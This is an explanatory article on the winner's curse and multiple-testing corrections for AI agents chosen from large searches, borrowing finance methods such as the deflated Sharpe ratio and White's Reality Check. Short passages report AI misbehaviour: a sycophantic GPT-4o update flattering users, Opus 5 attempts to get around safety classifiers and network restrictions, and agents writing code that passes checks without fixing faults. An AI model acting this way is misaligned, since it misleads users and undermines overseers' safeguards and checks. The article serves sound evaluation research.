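# Multiple-testing corrections for evaluating agents selected from large searches over policies

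## Choosing one agent from many candidates

Multiple-testing corrections are statistical methods for judging a result selected from many. Ten heads in a row would be suspicious from the only coin tossed, but not from the best of a thousand coins. Finance needs these corrections because an investment firm can simulate thousands of trading rules and offer clients the one with the highest simulated profit. Developers of AI agents now do much the same when they produce many versions, score them all and keep the top scorer. That agent's score tends to exceed its true performance because luck helped it rank first, a tendency statisticians call the winner's curse.

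An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions. For example, it might read a bug report, open the files, change the code and run the tests. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Two versions of an agent that act differently have different policies, even if their instructions differ by only one sentence. A search over policies produces many versions, called candidates, scores each on a set of tasks and keeps the best.

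### How a search picks its winner

The candidates may be checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at successive stages of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes testing several checkpoints before release. A developer can also keep the same model and vary the prompt, the written instructions it receives. The tool GEPA automates this by having a language model study one prompt's failures and write another. It returns the prompt that scores best on a set of tasks that it reuses throughout the run (Hu and Tang, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, 2026).

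Other searches vary the design around the model, including how often the agent calls the model, in what order, and how it checks an answer before giving it. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) represents each design as a Python program. Its search starts from hand-made designs and keeps five at a time. In each generation, a language model combines pairs of them into two new programs, and the search keeps a new program only if it scores among the top five. Evolutionary program search applies the same loop to code of any kind. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes the usual parts: a population of programs, a language model that rewrites one or more parents after seeing their scores, and an automated evaluator that scores the result.

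Whatever the search varies, it usually ends with the same step. *Organon* (2026), which concerns program search for scientific discovery, gives it as a formula:

x̂ ∈ arg max f(x), for x in {x₀, x₁, …, xₙ}

Here x₀ is the starting program, x₁ to xₙ are the candidates evaluated during the run, f is the score, and x̂ is the program the search returns. The winner's score does not reveal n, so the developer has to disclose the trial count, meaning the number of candidates scored before the winner was reported, including those discarded. Developers do not always do so. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. The ranking's operators let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best.

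The selection set, which machine-learning papers usually call a validation set, contains the tasks whose scores decide which candidate is kept. A fresh test uses tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the candidate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite other agents, separates selection from testing by dividing tasks into three groups. The rewriting agent may see results on the training tasks, only scores on the validation tasks decide which candidates survive, and the test tasks stay out of the search. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise measured their headline result, a mean accuracy of 82.0% over six benchmarks, on test tasks outside the search. Hu and Tang point out that in self-improving systems, the score that decides what to keep is also the one logged as progress. They define inflation as that score minus the accuracy on tasks outside the selection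 set.

People then use scores to claim that the agent is capable and that it is safe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes both claims, reporting that the model is the new leader in performance and has the best results to date on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. The two claims need different evidence, because capability depends mostly on average performance while safety often depends on the worst cases. An agent that repairs 70% of software faults is useful although it fails on the rest, but one deleted customer database can outweigh thousands of completed tasks. A search that keeps the agent with the best coding score does not select for safe conduct, and it may select against it where cutting corners raises the score.

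A top safety score applies only to the behavior that was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports another set of tests, in which the model worked as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards and refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

### Strategies and backtests

A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling, so it is a policy in the sense above. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a popular example, the crossing of moving averages. The trader owns a share whenever its average price over the last m days exceeds its average over the last n days, where m is smaller than n. The rule doesn't specify the values of m and n, so the researcher tries many pairs. With periods of up to 250 days, there are 31,125 pairs, each a candidate policy.

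The researcher scores each candidate with a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past market data. A track record consists of the returns that a fund or strategy actually earned. Investors often summarize either one with the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the riskless rate (roughly, what a government bond pays) divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats the riskless rate by 6 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Investors divide by the standard deviation because they prefer a steady gain to an erratic one of the same average size. A success rate p on pass-or-fail tasks needs no such division, because p determines the standard deviation of a single result, √(p(1 − p)).

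Bailey and colleagues note that the standard deviation can mislead when returns are lopsided or prone to extremes. A fund with a high Sharpe ratio may therefore be at risk of a large loss that has not yet occurred, a weakness of the ratio that matters for safety as well.

In finance, in-sample performance is measured on the data used to design a strategy, and out-of-sample performance is measured on other data. These correspond to an agent's scores on the selection set and on a fresh test. Fresh data are harder to get in markets because new prices arrive only as time passes, while a developer of agents can often write more tasks. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised results six months later, on prices that did not yet exist.

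Choosing a fund manager poses the same problem as choosing a strategy. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, imagines a collection of funds whose managers have no skill. The fund with the best record is no better than the others, but an investor who ignored that it was selected for its record would credit its manager with substantial skill.

In some recent work, the agent search and the strategy search are the same. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) ran language-model agents that propose, backtest and revise trading strategies, with up to a hundred candidates per search. The paper splits the winner's score into genuine edge, which tends to repeat on new data, and selection luck, which does not.

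### A thousand equal agents

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 candidate agents on 500 tasks each. Every agent has a true success rate of 70%, meaning that it would succeed on 70% of an endless supply of such tasks. The developer sees only the scores, which vary by chance, and keeps the agent with the highest one. Suppose also that the scores are independent of one another, though this is seldom true of real candidates, which are often near-copies of a common parent.

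The scale of the invented case is plausible. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a public ranking of 173 models on 500 software tasks and estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. In the invented case, every candidate's true score is known to be 70%, so a candidate's inflation is its measured score minus 70%.

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a rate p measured on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In this case it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about two percentage points, so a score of 68% or 72% is ordinary for any one of these agents.

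A null hypothesis is the default assumption that a test is designed to challenge, such as "this candidate's true success rate is no higher than 70%". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A single agent with a true rate of 70% has about a 3% chance of solving 370 or more of the 500 tasks, so a score of 74% has a p-value of about 0.03. A common mistake is to read this as a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true, when in this example it is certainly true. Researchers often declare a result positive when its p-value is below 0.05. Such a result is a false positive if the null hypothesis is true.

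The discussion so far applies to a single test planned in advance. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The expected number of false positives is one. Bailey and colleagues use the same arithmetic to warn that a researcher needs only about 20 trials to find a specification that falsely passes a test at the 95% confidence level.

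The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. If 100 agents pass a screen for being better than 70%, and the screen has a false discovery rate of 10%, about ten of them will typically be no better than 70%. That is tolerable for a shortlist that will be tested further. A developer about to release a single agent has more reason to care about the family-wise error rate, since one false positive is enough to lead to the wrong choice.

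### Three ways a winner can disappoint

A selected agent may do worse in use than its score suggested because it was lucky in the evaluation, because the score measured the wrong thing, or because its harms were too rare or came too late for the evaluator to see. More than one of these causes can apply to the same agent, but each takes different evidence to establish.

Among the thousand equal agents, the highest score is due entirely to luck. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) gives a real example from a search over repositories of code and notes through which an agent operates other software. One repository scored 73.33% on its first evaluation, the highest first score in the search, but averaged 60.00% over repeated evaluations. Further evaluation exposes luck, and fresh tasks are preferable because repeating the old ones averages out the randomness in the agent's runs but not the effect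 of which tasks were in the set. A statistical correction can also estimate the luck from the number of trials and the spread of the scores, without new data.

If a score measures the wrong thing, repeating the measurement does not fix it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well on the company's standard evaluations and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The user trial was in effect a fresh test, and running it with ten times as many users would probably have produced the same result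 with more confidence. Some expert testers had provided a different kind of evidence by reporting that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

A fresh test can detect part of this problem if it changes the task as well as the sample. One experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* scores a four-legged robot's policy on walking forward during the search and on jumping in the held-out test.

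Writers on AI tend to use Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, for both luck and faulty measures. Singh and colleagues apply it to companies that tune their models to a ranking, while Hu and Tang apply it to a decline that arises from noise alone. Using one name for both problems is unhelpful here, because correcting for the number of trials addresses the noise but does not fix a badly chosen measure.

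An accurate score that measures the right thing can also miss harm outside the evaluation window, meaning the tasks and time span in which the evaluator observes a candidate. Some harms are too rare to show up there. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 in internal use, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An agent that did something like this in one of every 10,000 tasks would have about a 95% chance of completing 500 tasks without doing it. In finance, according to Lo, an investor needs 475 years of data to estimate the yearly probability of an event with a standard error of one percentage point when the true probability is 5%.

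Other harms appear only later, as when an agent writes code that passes every check but fails a year afterwards because the number of users has grown. A fresh test of the same size and duration will most likely miss the failure too, however few candidates the developer tried. Evidence about such harms has to come from far more observations, from tests that deliberately create the rare circumstances, from examining how the agent works, or from watching it in real use for longer.

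## Why the best of many candidates scores too high

Each of the 1,000 equal agents scores its true rate of 70% plus 2.05 percentage points times Z, where 2.05 points is the standard error and Z is the agent's luck in standard errors. With 500 tasks, Z closely follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. On average, the winner's score is inflated by 2.05 points times the expected value of the largest of 1,000 such Zs.

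### The expected maximum

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single Z is at most x. The largest of N independent Zs is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ᴺ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives its mean:

E[max] = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the bell curve. For N = 1,000, the integral is about 3.24, so the winner's expected score is 70 + 3.24 × 2.05, or about 76.6%, which is roughly 383 of 500 tasks. If the developer had tested only that agent, this score would have had a p-value below 0.001, even though the agent is no better than the other 999.

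The maximum grows slowly with N because large values of Z are so rare. The chance that Z exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The winner tends to lie near the height that one candidate in N exceeds, and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives this value as an upper bound on the expected maximum. The proof is short. For any positive number s,

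e^(s·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(s·max)] ≤ E[e^(sZ₁)] + … + E[e^(sZ_N)] = N e^(s²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward. The second holds because e^(s·max) is one of the terms in the sum and the others are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/s + s/2, and the right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The proof does not require the scores to be independent.

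As an estimate, √(2 ln N) is too high. For 50 candidates it gives 2.80 when the true value is 2.25, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge researchers to stop using it unless N is "fantastically large". Bailey and colleagues use a closer approximation with two terms:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a single Z exceeds with probability 1/N. The formula works because the distribution of the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution as N grows. A Gumbel distribution has a longer tail above its peak than below it, and its mean lies above the peak by γ times its scale. The first Φ⁻¹ value in the formula gives the peak, and the gap between the two Φ⁻¹ values gives the scale. The deflated Sharpe ratio, one of finance's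 corrections for the number of strategies tried, uses the same approximation.

| Candidates (N) | Exact expected maximum | Two-term approximation | √(2 ln N) | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 73.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 76.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 80.0% |

Going from one candidate to ten inflates the winner's score by about as much as going from a thousand to a million, so even small searches deserve suspicion. The number of tasks has a stronger effect, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Using 2,000 tasks instead of 500 would halve the inflation, giving the best of the thousand agents an expected score of 73.3%. Halving it by trying fewer candidates would require stopping at about 12.

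Lo made the same calculation for the imagined funds without skill, assuming each fund's excess return per unit of risk follows the standard normal distribution.

| Funds | Expected statistic of the best fund | Standard deviation | Range containing 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | −0.06 to 2.57 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 to 2.80 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.50 | 1.20 to 3.14 |

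The standard deviation falls as the number of funds rises, and Lo warns that this gives a false appearance of stable performance. The same effect occurs with the thousand agents, where the winner would score between about 75.5% and 78.3% in 95% of such searches. A developer who repeated the search with new agents and new tasks would get a similar figure, and might take the agreement as confirmation.

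### Scores on shared tasks

The agents all attempt the same 500 tasks, so their luck is not independent, although we have treated it that way so far. If the set happens to contain more easy tasks than usual, every agent's score rises. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that scores on the same questions are likely to be positively correlated even across unrelated models, if the models agree somewhat on which questions are hard. Candidates from one search should agree on this more than unrelated models do.

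In the simplest model, every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ. Each agent's luck is √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × U, where C is the luck all the agents share and U is the agent's own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which agent wins, and it averages zero. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent scores. Owen and Steck (1962) also showed how to obtain the variances and other moments of the ranked values from the independent case, in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*.

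At a correlation of 0.75, the multiplier is √0.25, or one half. The winner's expected score falls from 76.6% to 73.3%, which is about the expected best score among 12 independent agents. The effective number of trials is therefore about 12, although the developer scored a thousand agents.

Real correlations vary from pair to pair, since two descendants of the same parent resemble each other more than distant relatives do. Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, uses Slepian's lemma to show that if the means and variances of a set of normal variables stay fixed while their correlations rise, high values of the maximum become less likely. A developer who treats correlated candidates as independent will therefore overestimate the average inflation.

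The overestimate can be large. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, all the candidates in a generation shared 40% to 56% of the noise variance in their measured gains, because they were tested on the same tasks and compared with the same existing instruction.

The shared luck still affects the winner's score, even though it averages to zero over many task sets. At a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of that score rises from about 0.7 points to 1.8. A developer who happened to draw an easy set would get scores that are too high for all thousand candidates, and could not detect this with any formula based on the number of candidates.

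Shared luck does cancel when the developer compares two agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. For two of the equal agents, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points if their scores are independent and 1.4 points if the correlation is 0.75.

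Pairing doesn't account for the number of comparisons, though. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model outranked another were supported only when the analysis included both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

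### When some candidates really are better

A search would be pointless if all candidates were equal. Suppose instead that their true success rates vary around 70%, with variance s², while the noise in each score has variance e². The variance of the measured scores is then s² + e², if the noise is independent of the true rates. The reliability ratio is the share of that variance that comes from true differences:

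h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If the true rates and the noise both follow normal distributions, a candidate with measured score M has an expected true rate of 70% + h²(M − 70%). So if h² is 0.5, on average half of a candidate's lead over the average is real. This also applies to the winner, because when the noise is independent, the other candidates' scores add no information about its true rate. Testing more candidates tends to increase the winner's lead, but doesn't change the fraction of that lead expected to be real.

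If the true rates have a standard deviation of one point and the standard error stays at 2.05 points, the reliability ratio is 1/(1 + 4.2), or 0.19. The best of a thousand candidates would score 77.4% on average and have a true rate of 71.4%. If the true rates varied as much as the noise, the ratio would be 0.5, and the winner would score 79.4% with a true rate of 74.7%. The second winner is a much better agent, and its score is inflated by 4.7 points instead of 6.0, even though that score is further above the average.

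Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. Hu and Tang applied it to self-improving agents and found that with 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over its generation was real.

Testing all candidates on the same tasks helps because luck that raises every score equally doesn't obscure the differences between them. Only the unshared noise therefore belongs in the ratio. If the true rates have a standard deviation of one point and the noise has a correlation of 0.75 between candidates, the ratio for comparing candidates rises from 0.19 to 0.49. The winner's expected true rate rises from 71.4% to 72.3%, and its score exceeds its true rate by an average of 2.4 points instead of 6.0.

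Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are each worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

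The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. An error in the 2006 paper's simulation made it appear to shrink faster than it does, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. A search can therefore usually pick the best option and still report a score that is too high. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

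### Luck and proxy error

All of this assumes that the score measures what the developer wants, apart from noise. Suppose the developer wants repairs that a program's maintainers would accept, but the score counts repairs that pass automated checks. Some agents write code that passes the checks without fixing the fault. Such an agent's pass rate would exceed its acceptance rate even on unlimited tasks. This gap is proxy error, a lasting difference between what the score measures and what the developer wants.

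A search selects for proxy error just as it selects for luck. Suppose the candidates' acceptance rates average 70%, their proxy errors average zero, and acceptance rate, proxy error and luck vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2.05 points. The highest scorer among a thousand candidates would have an expected score of 81.5%. Each of the three sources would contribute about 3.8 of the 11.5 points above the average.

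On a fresh test, the winner's luck would average zero, so it would score about 77.7%. Its acceptance rate would be 73.8%. The fresh test removes the inflation but leaves the 3.8 points of proxy error.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the general tendency regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The term covers both luck and proxy error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives drafting basketball players by height alone as an example of proxy error.

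*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, using Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying the winner's lead by the reliability ratio. The correction is easy for luck, because the developer can estimate its variance by repeating the test. Proxy error is harder to correct, because estimating its variance requires a separate measurement of the goal, such as maintainers' reviews of a sample of repairs.

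Under regressional Goodhart, the winner is worse than its score suggests, but in the example above it is still better than the average candidate. Extremal Goodhart can be more damaging, because the relation between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extreme values that a search selects. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a relation to ordinary cases, leaving out terms that are negligible there but large at the extremes. Or the relation may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

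The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law applies only very weakly. Extreme discrepancies are much more common if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result, so a search large enough to reach those scores finds worse agents as it grows.

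A fresh sample may not reveal this kind of extreme. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study policies that assign treatments to people. Researchers often have records only of treatments that someone else chose, so they fit a model that predicts the outcome of any treatment, choose the policy with the best predicted outcomes and report those predictions as its benefit. To guard against the winner's curse, some split the sample, fit one model to choose the policy and fit another on separate data to evaluate it.

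The paper constructs a case in which this precaution achieves nothing. The treatment is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The true outcome rises linearly from zero at t = 0 to its maximum y at t = t₀, then falls linearly to zero at t = 1. The researcher has unlimited, noiseless data on randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The model is misspecified because no slope can match the true outcomes. The best-fitting slope is (1 + t₀)y/2, so a researcher using the model would choose the largest dose, t = 1, and predict an outcome of (1 + t₀)y/2, when the true outcome is zero.

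If t₀ is 0.99, the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the best achievable. The model looks excellent by ordinary standards, since its typical error over all doses is about 6% of y. Nearly all of that error lies in the last hundredth of the range, which contains little of the data but includes the dose the optimizer selects. Splitting the sample does not change this, because the second half yields the same line. In general, the bias in such an evaluation is the model's average error on the treatments the policy selects, which can be large even if the average error over the historical data is zero.

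Giving the recommended dose to a few new patients would expose the failure at once. Bastani and colleagues therefore favour evaluations that use observed outcomes of the chosen treatments, from held-out data in which treatment was randomized. They add that when researchers choose among a fixed, finite set of policies, evaluation is usually unbiased and the existing corrections for the winner's curse work well. This applies to agents that each attempt real tasks with a reliable check on success, but not to agents scored by another model trained to predict human ratings. A second scoring model trained on separate ratings may well make the same errors as the first, so people would have to rate the winner's new work themselves.

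Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 evaluated their policies with a fitted model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. To see how much this could matter, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities. They based the simulation on a published study but designed it so that no policy could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The standard method still reported gains of about 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% in the published literature. The published gains may still be partly real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique privately, the team behind one of the original refugee studies produced new estimates without a predictive model, and these established an improvement.

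## How finance corrects for the number of strategies tried

An investor who knows how well a search's winner tends to do by luck alone still has to judge whether a particular winner did better than that. Some of finance's methods for this need only the winner's p-value and the number of strategies tried. Others need the full record of every strategy in the search, but they also account for how similar the strategies are.

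### Adjusting p-values

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, M. Accepting only results with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and accepts at least as many results. It multiplies the smallest p-value by M, the next by M − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. The multiplier can shrink because, unless the first rejection was already an error, it removed a false null hypothesis and left at most M − 1 that could produce a false positive.

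The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by M/i, where M is the number of strategies tried. Then, working down from the largest p-value, it lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the next one up to match it. The procedure controls the rate when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version does so under any dependence, but multiplies the p-values by a further factor, c(M) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M.

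Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, compare the methods on six strategies, for which c(6) is 2.45.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.132 |
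| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.147 |

Five strategies have p-values below 0.05 before any correction. One remains significant after Bonferroni, two after Holm and four after either version of Benjamini-Hochberg. Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value at 0.06 in the last column. The full procedure also multiplies it by c(M), but this doesn't change how many strategies remain significant. They recommend Benjamini-Hochberg for investment and reserve control of the family-wise error rate for cases like a space mission, where one part failing can be catastrophic.

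An agent tested alone on 500 tasks against a baseline of 70% needs 368 successes to get a p-value below 0.05. If it is the best of a thousand agents, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 390 successes, or 78.0%. If all thousand agents are only as good as the baseline, the best will typically have 383 successes, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006 before correction and 0.6 after. Agents tested on the same tasks usually have positively correlated scores, so the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure should be adequate for choosing a shortlist.

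### Discounting the Sharpe ratio

Investors think in Sharpe ratios, so Harvey and Liu convert the adjusted p-value back into one. The t-ratio is a strategy's mean return divided by its standard error, which equals the Sharpe ratio per period times √T for a record of T periods. It gives the ordinary p-value, p. If the researcher tried N independent strategies, the chance that the best would look at least this good by luck is

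p_adjusted = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The discounted Sharpe ratio is the ratio that would give, in a single test, the p-value adjusted for the number of trials. For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008 in a single test. Adjusting for 200 trials raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a discounted ratio of 0.32.

Investors commonly cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu argue that this is too harsh on strong results and too lenient on weak ones, and they illustrate the problem with three well-known strategies. The value strategy buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's earnings, momentum buys shares that have recently risen, and "betting against beta" favors shares that swing less than the market, because they tend to earn more than their risk warrants.

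| Strategy | Reported annual Sharpe ratio | After 10 trials | After 50 trials | After 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The discount is uneven because the tail of the bell curve falls proportionally faster the farther out it goes. Lowering a t-ratio from 7.29 to 6.64 multiplies its p-value by 50, whereas a t-ratio of 2.99 has to fall to about 1.5 for the same increase. Betting against beta also has a much longer record, which raises its t-ratio for a given Sharpe ratio.

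The same conversion works for success rates. If the best of a thousand independent candidates scores 76.6% against a baseline of 70%, its discounted score is about 70.3%. A winner that scores 80% is discounted to about 77%. These discounted scores express the strength of the evidence and do not estimate the winner's true success rate. That estimate depends on how much the candidates really differ, which cannot be inferred from the trial count.

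Harvey and Liu also express the correction as a minimum return. A strategy with annual volatility of 10% and 20 years of monthly data needs an average return of 4.4% a year to pass a single test at the 5% level. After 300 tests, it needs 7.4% under Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli and 8.4% under Bonferroni.

### Resampling the whole search

If a thousand candidates were exact copies of ten agents, Bonferroni would still multiply each p-value by a thousand. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) avoids this by estimating how well the best of the strategies would do by luck, given how correlated their performance is. The null hypothesis is that no strategy has higher expected performance than a benchmark, such as holding the market.

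For each strategy k, the researcher subtracts the benchmark's result from the strategy's result on each of n days and averages the differences to get f̄ₖ. The test statistic is the largest of them, scaled by the length of the record:

V = max over k of √n f̄ₖ

The researcher then draws n days at random from the record, with replacement, and recalculates every strategy's average on those same days. Call the new averages f̄ₖ*. The largest deviation in this resample is

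V* = max over k of √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ)

Subtracting f̄ₖ removes each strategy's measured advantage, so V* reflects luck alone. Using the same days for every strategy preserves the correlations between strategies without having to estimate them. Because market returns on neighbouring days can be correlated, White draws runs of consecutive days instead of single days. After 500 or 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of V* values that exceed V.

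White tested 3,654 models for predicting the daily return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each model used three of 29 indicators, such as recent price trends, and the test covered 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when White treated it as the only one tried. Correcting for the full search raised the p-value to 0.367, so a search like this would produce an equally good winner by luck more than a third of the time.

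The result of a correction depends on which strategies the researcher includes. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded the set of 26 trading rules from an earlier study to cover the wider family those rules came from, then tested the larger set on 100 years of daily prices. Including poor and erratic strategies can make it too hard for the others to pass White's test, because the test treats every strategy as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability reduces the influence of these strategies, and *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes it as less conservative than White's.

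White's test only establishes whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf's 2005 stepwise version identifies all the strategies that do, as *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes, and still controls the family-wise error rate. It accepts every strategy whose statistic exceeds a threshold set by the resampled maximum, removes those strategies, and calculates a lower threshold from the rest, repeating until no more strategies pass.

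When the candidates are agents, tasks take the place of days. The developer scores each candidate 1 or 0 on each task, subtracts the existing agent's score on that task, and resamples the tasks. One of White's performance measures has the same form. It is the share of days on which a model correctly predicts the market's direction, minus the share for a simple benchmark. The developer can draw independent tasks one at a time, but if many tasks come from the same software project, they should draw whole projects.

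Suppose the thousand equal agents' scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, and the developer compares the agents with an existing one of the same quality. The winner would need to lead the existing agent by about 5.6 percentage points on the shared tasks under Bonferroni, and by about 5.1 under the Reality Check. The difference is small because every pair of agents is equally correlated. It would be much larger if the search consisted of near-copies.

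The method also suits a long search because the researcher can add candidates one at a time, keeping only the resamples and the largest values of V and V* so far. Separate teams that agree to use the same resamples can therefore pool their searches without revealing their strategies.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of trials and returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their method first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N strategies would be expected to reach by luck:

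SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V now stands for the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, and the bracket is the two-term approximation to the expected maximum. The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner exceeds that bar:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR²/4) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, not per year, and T is the number of returns in its record. The skewness γ₃ is negative when returns have a longer tail of losses than of gains. The kurtosis γ₄ is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a positive measured Sharpe ratio less reliable, so they enlarge the denominator. Both are calculated from the observed returns, so they don't reflect a large loss that has not yet happened.

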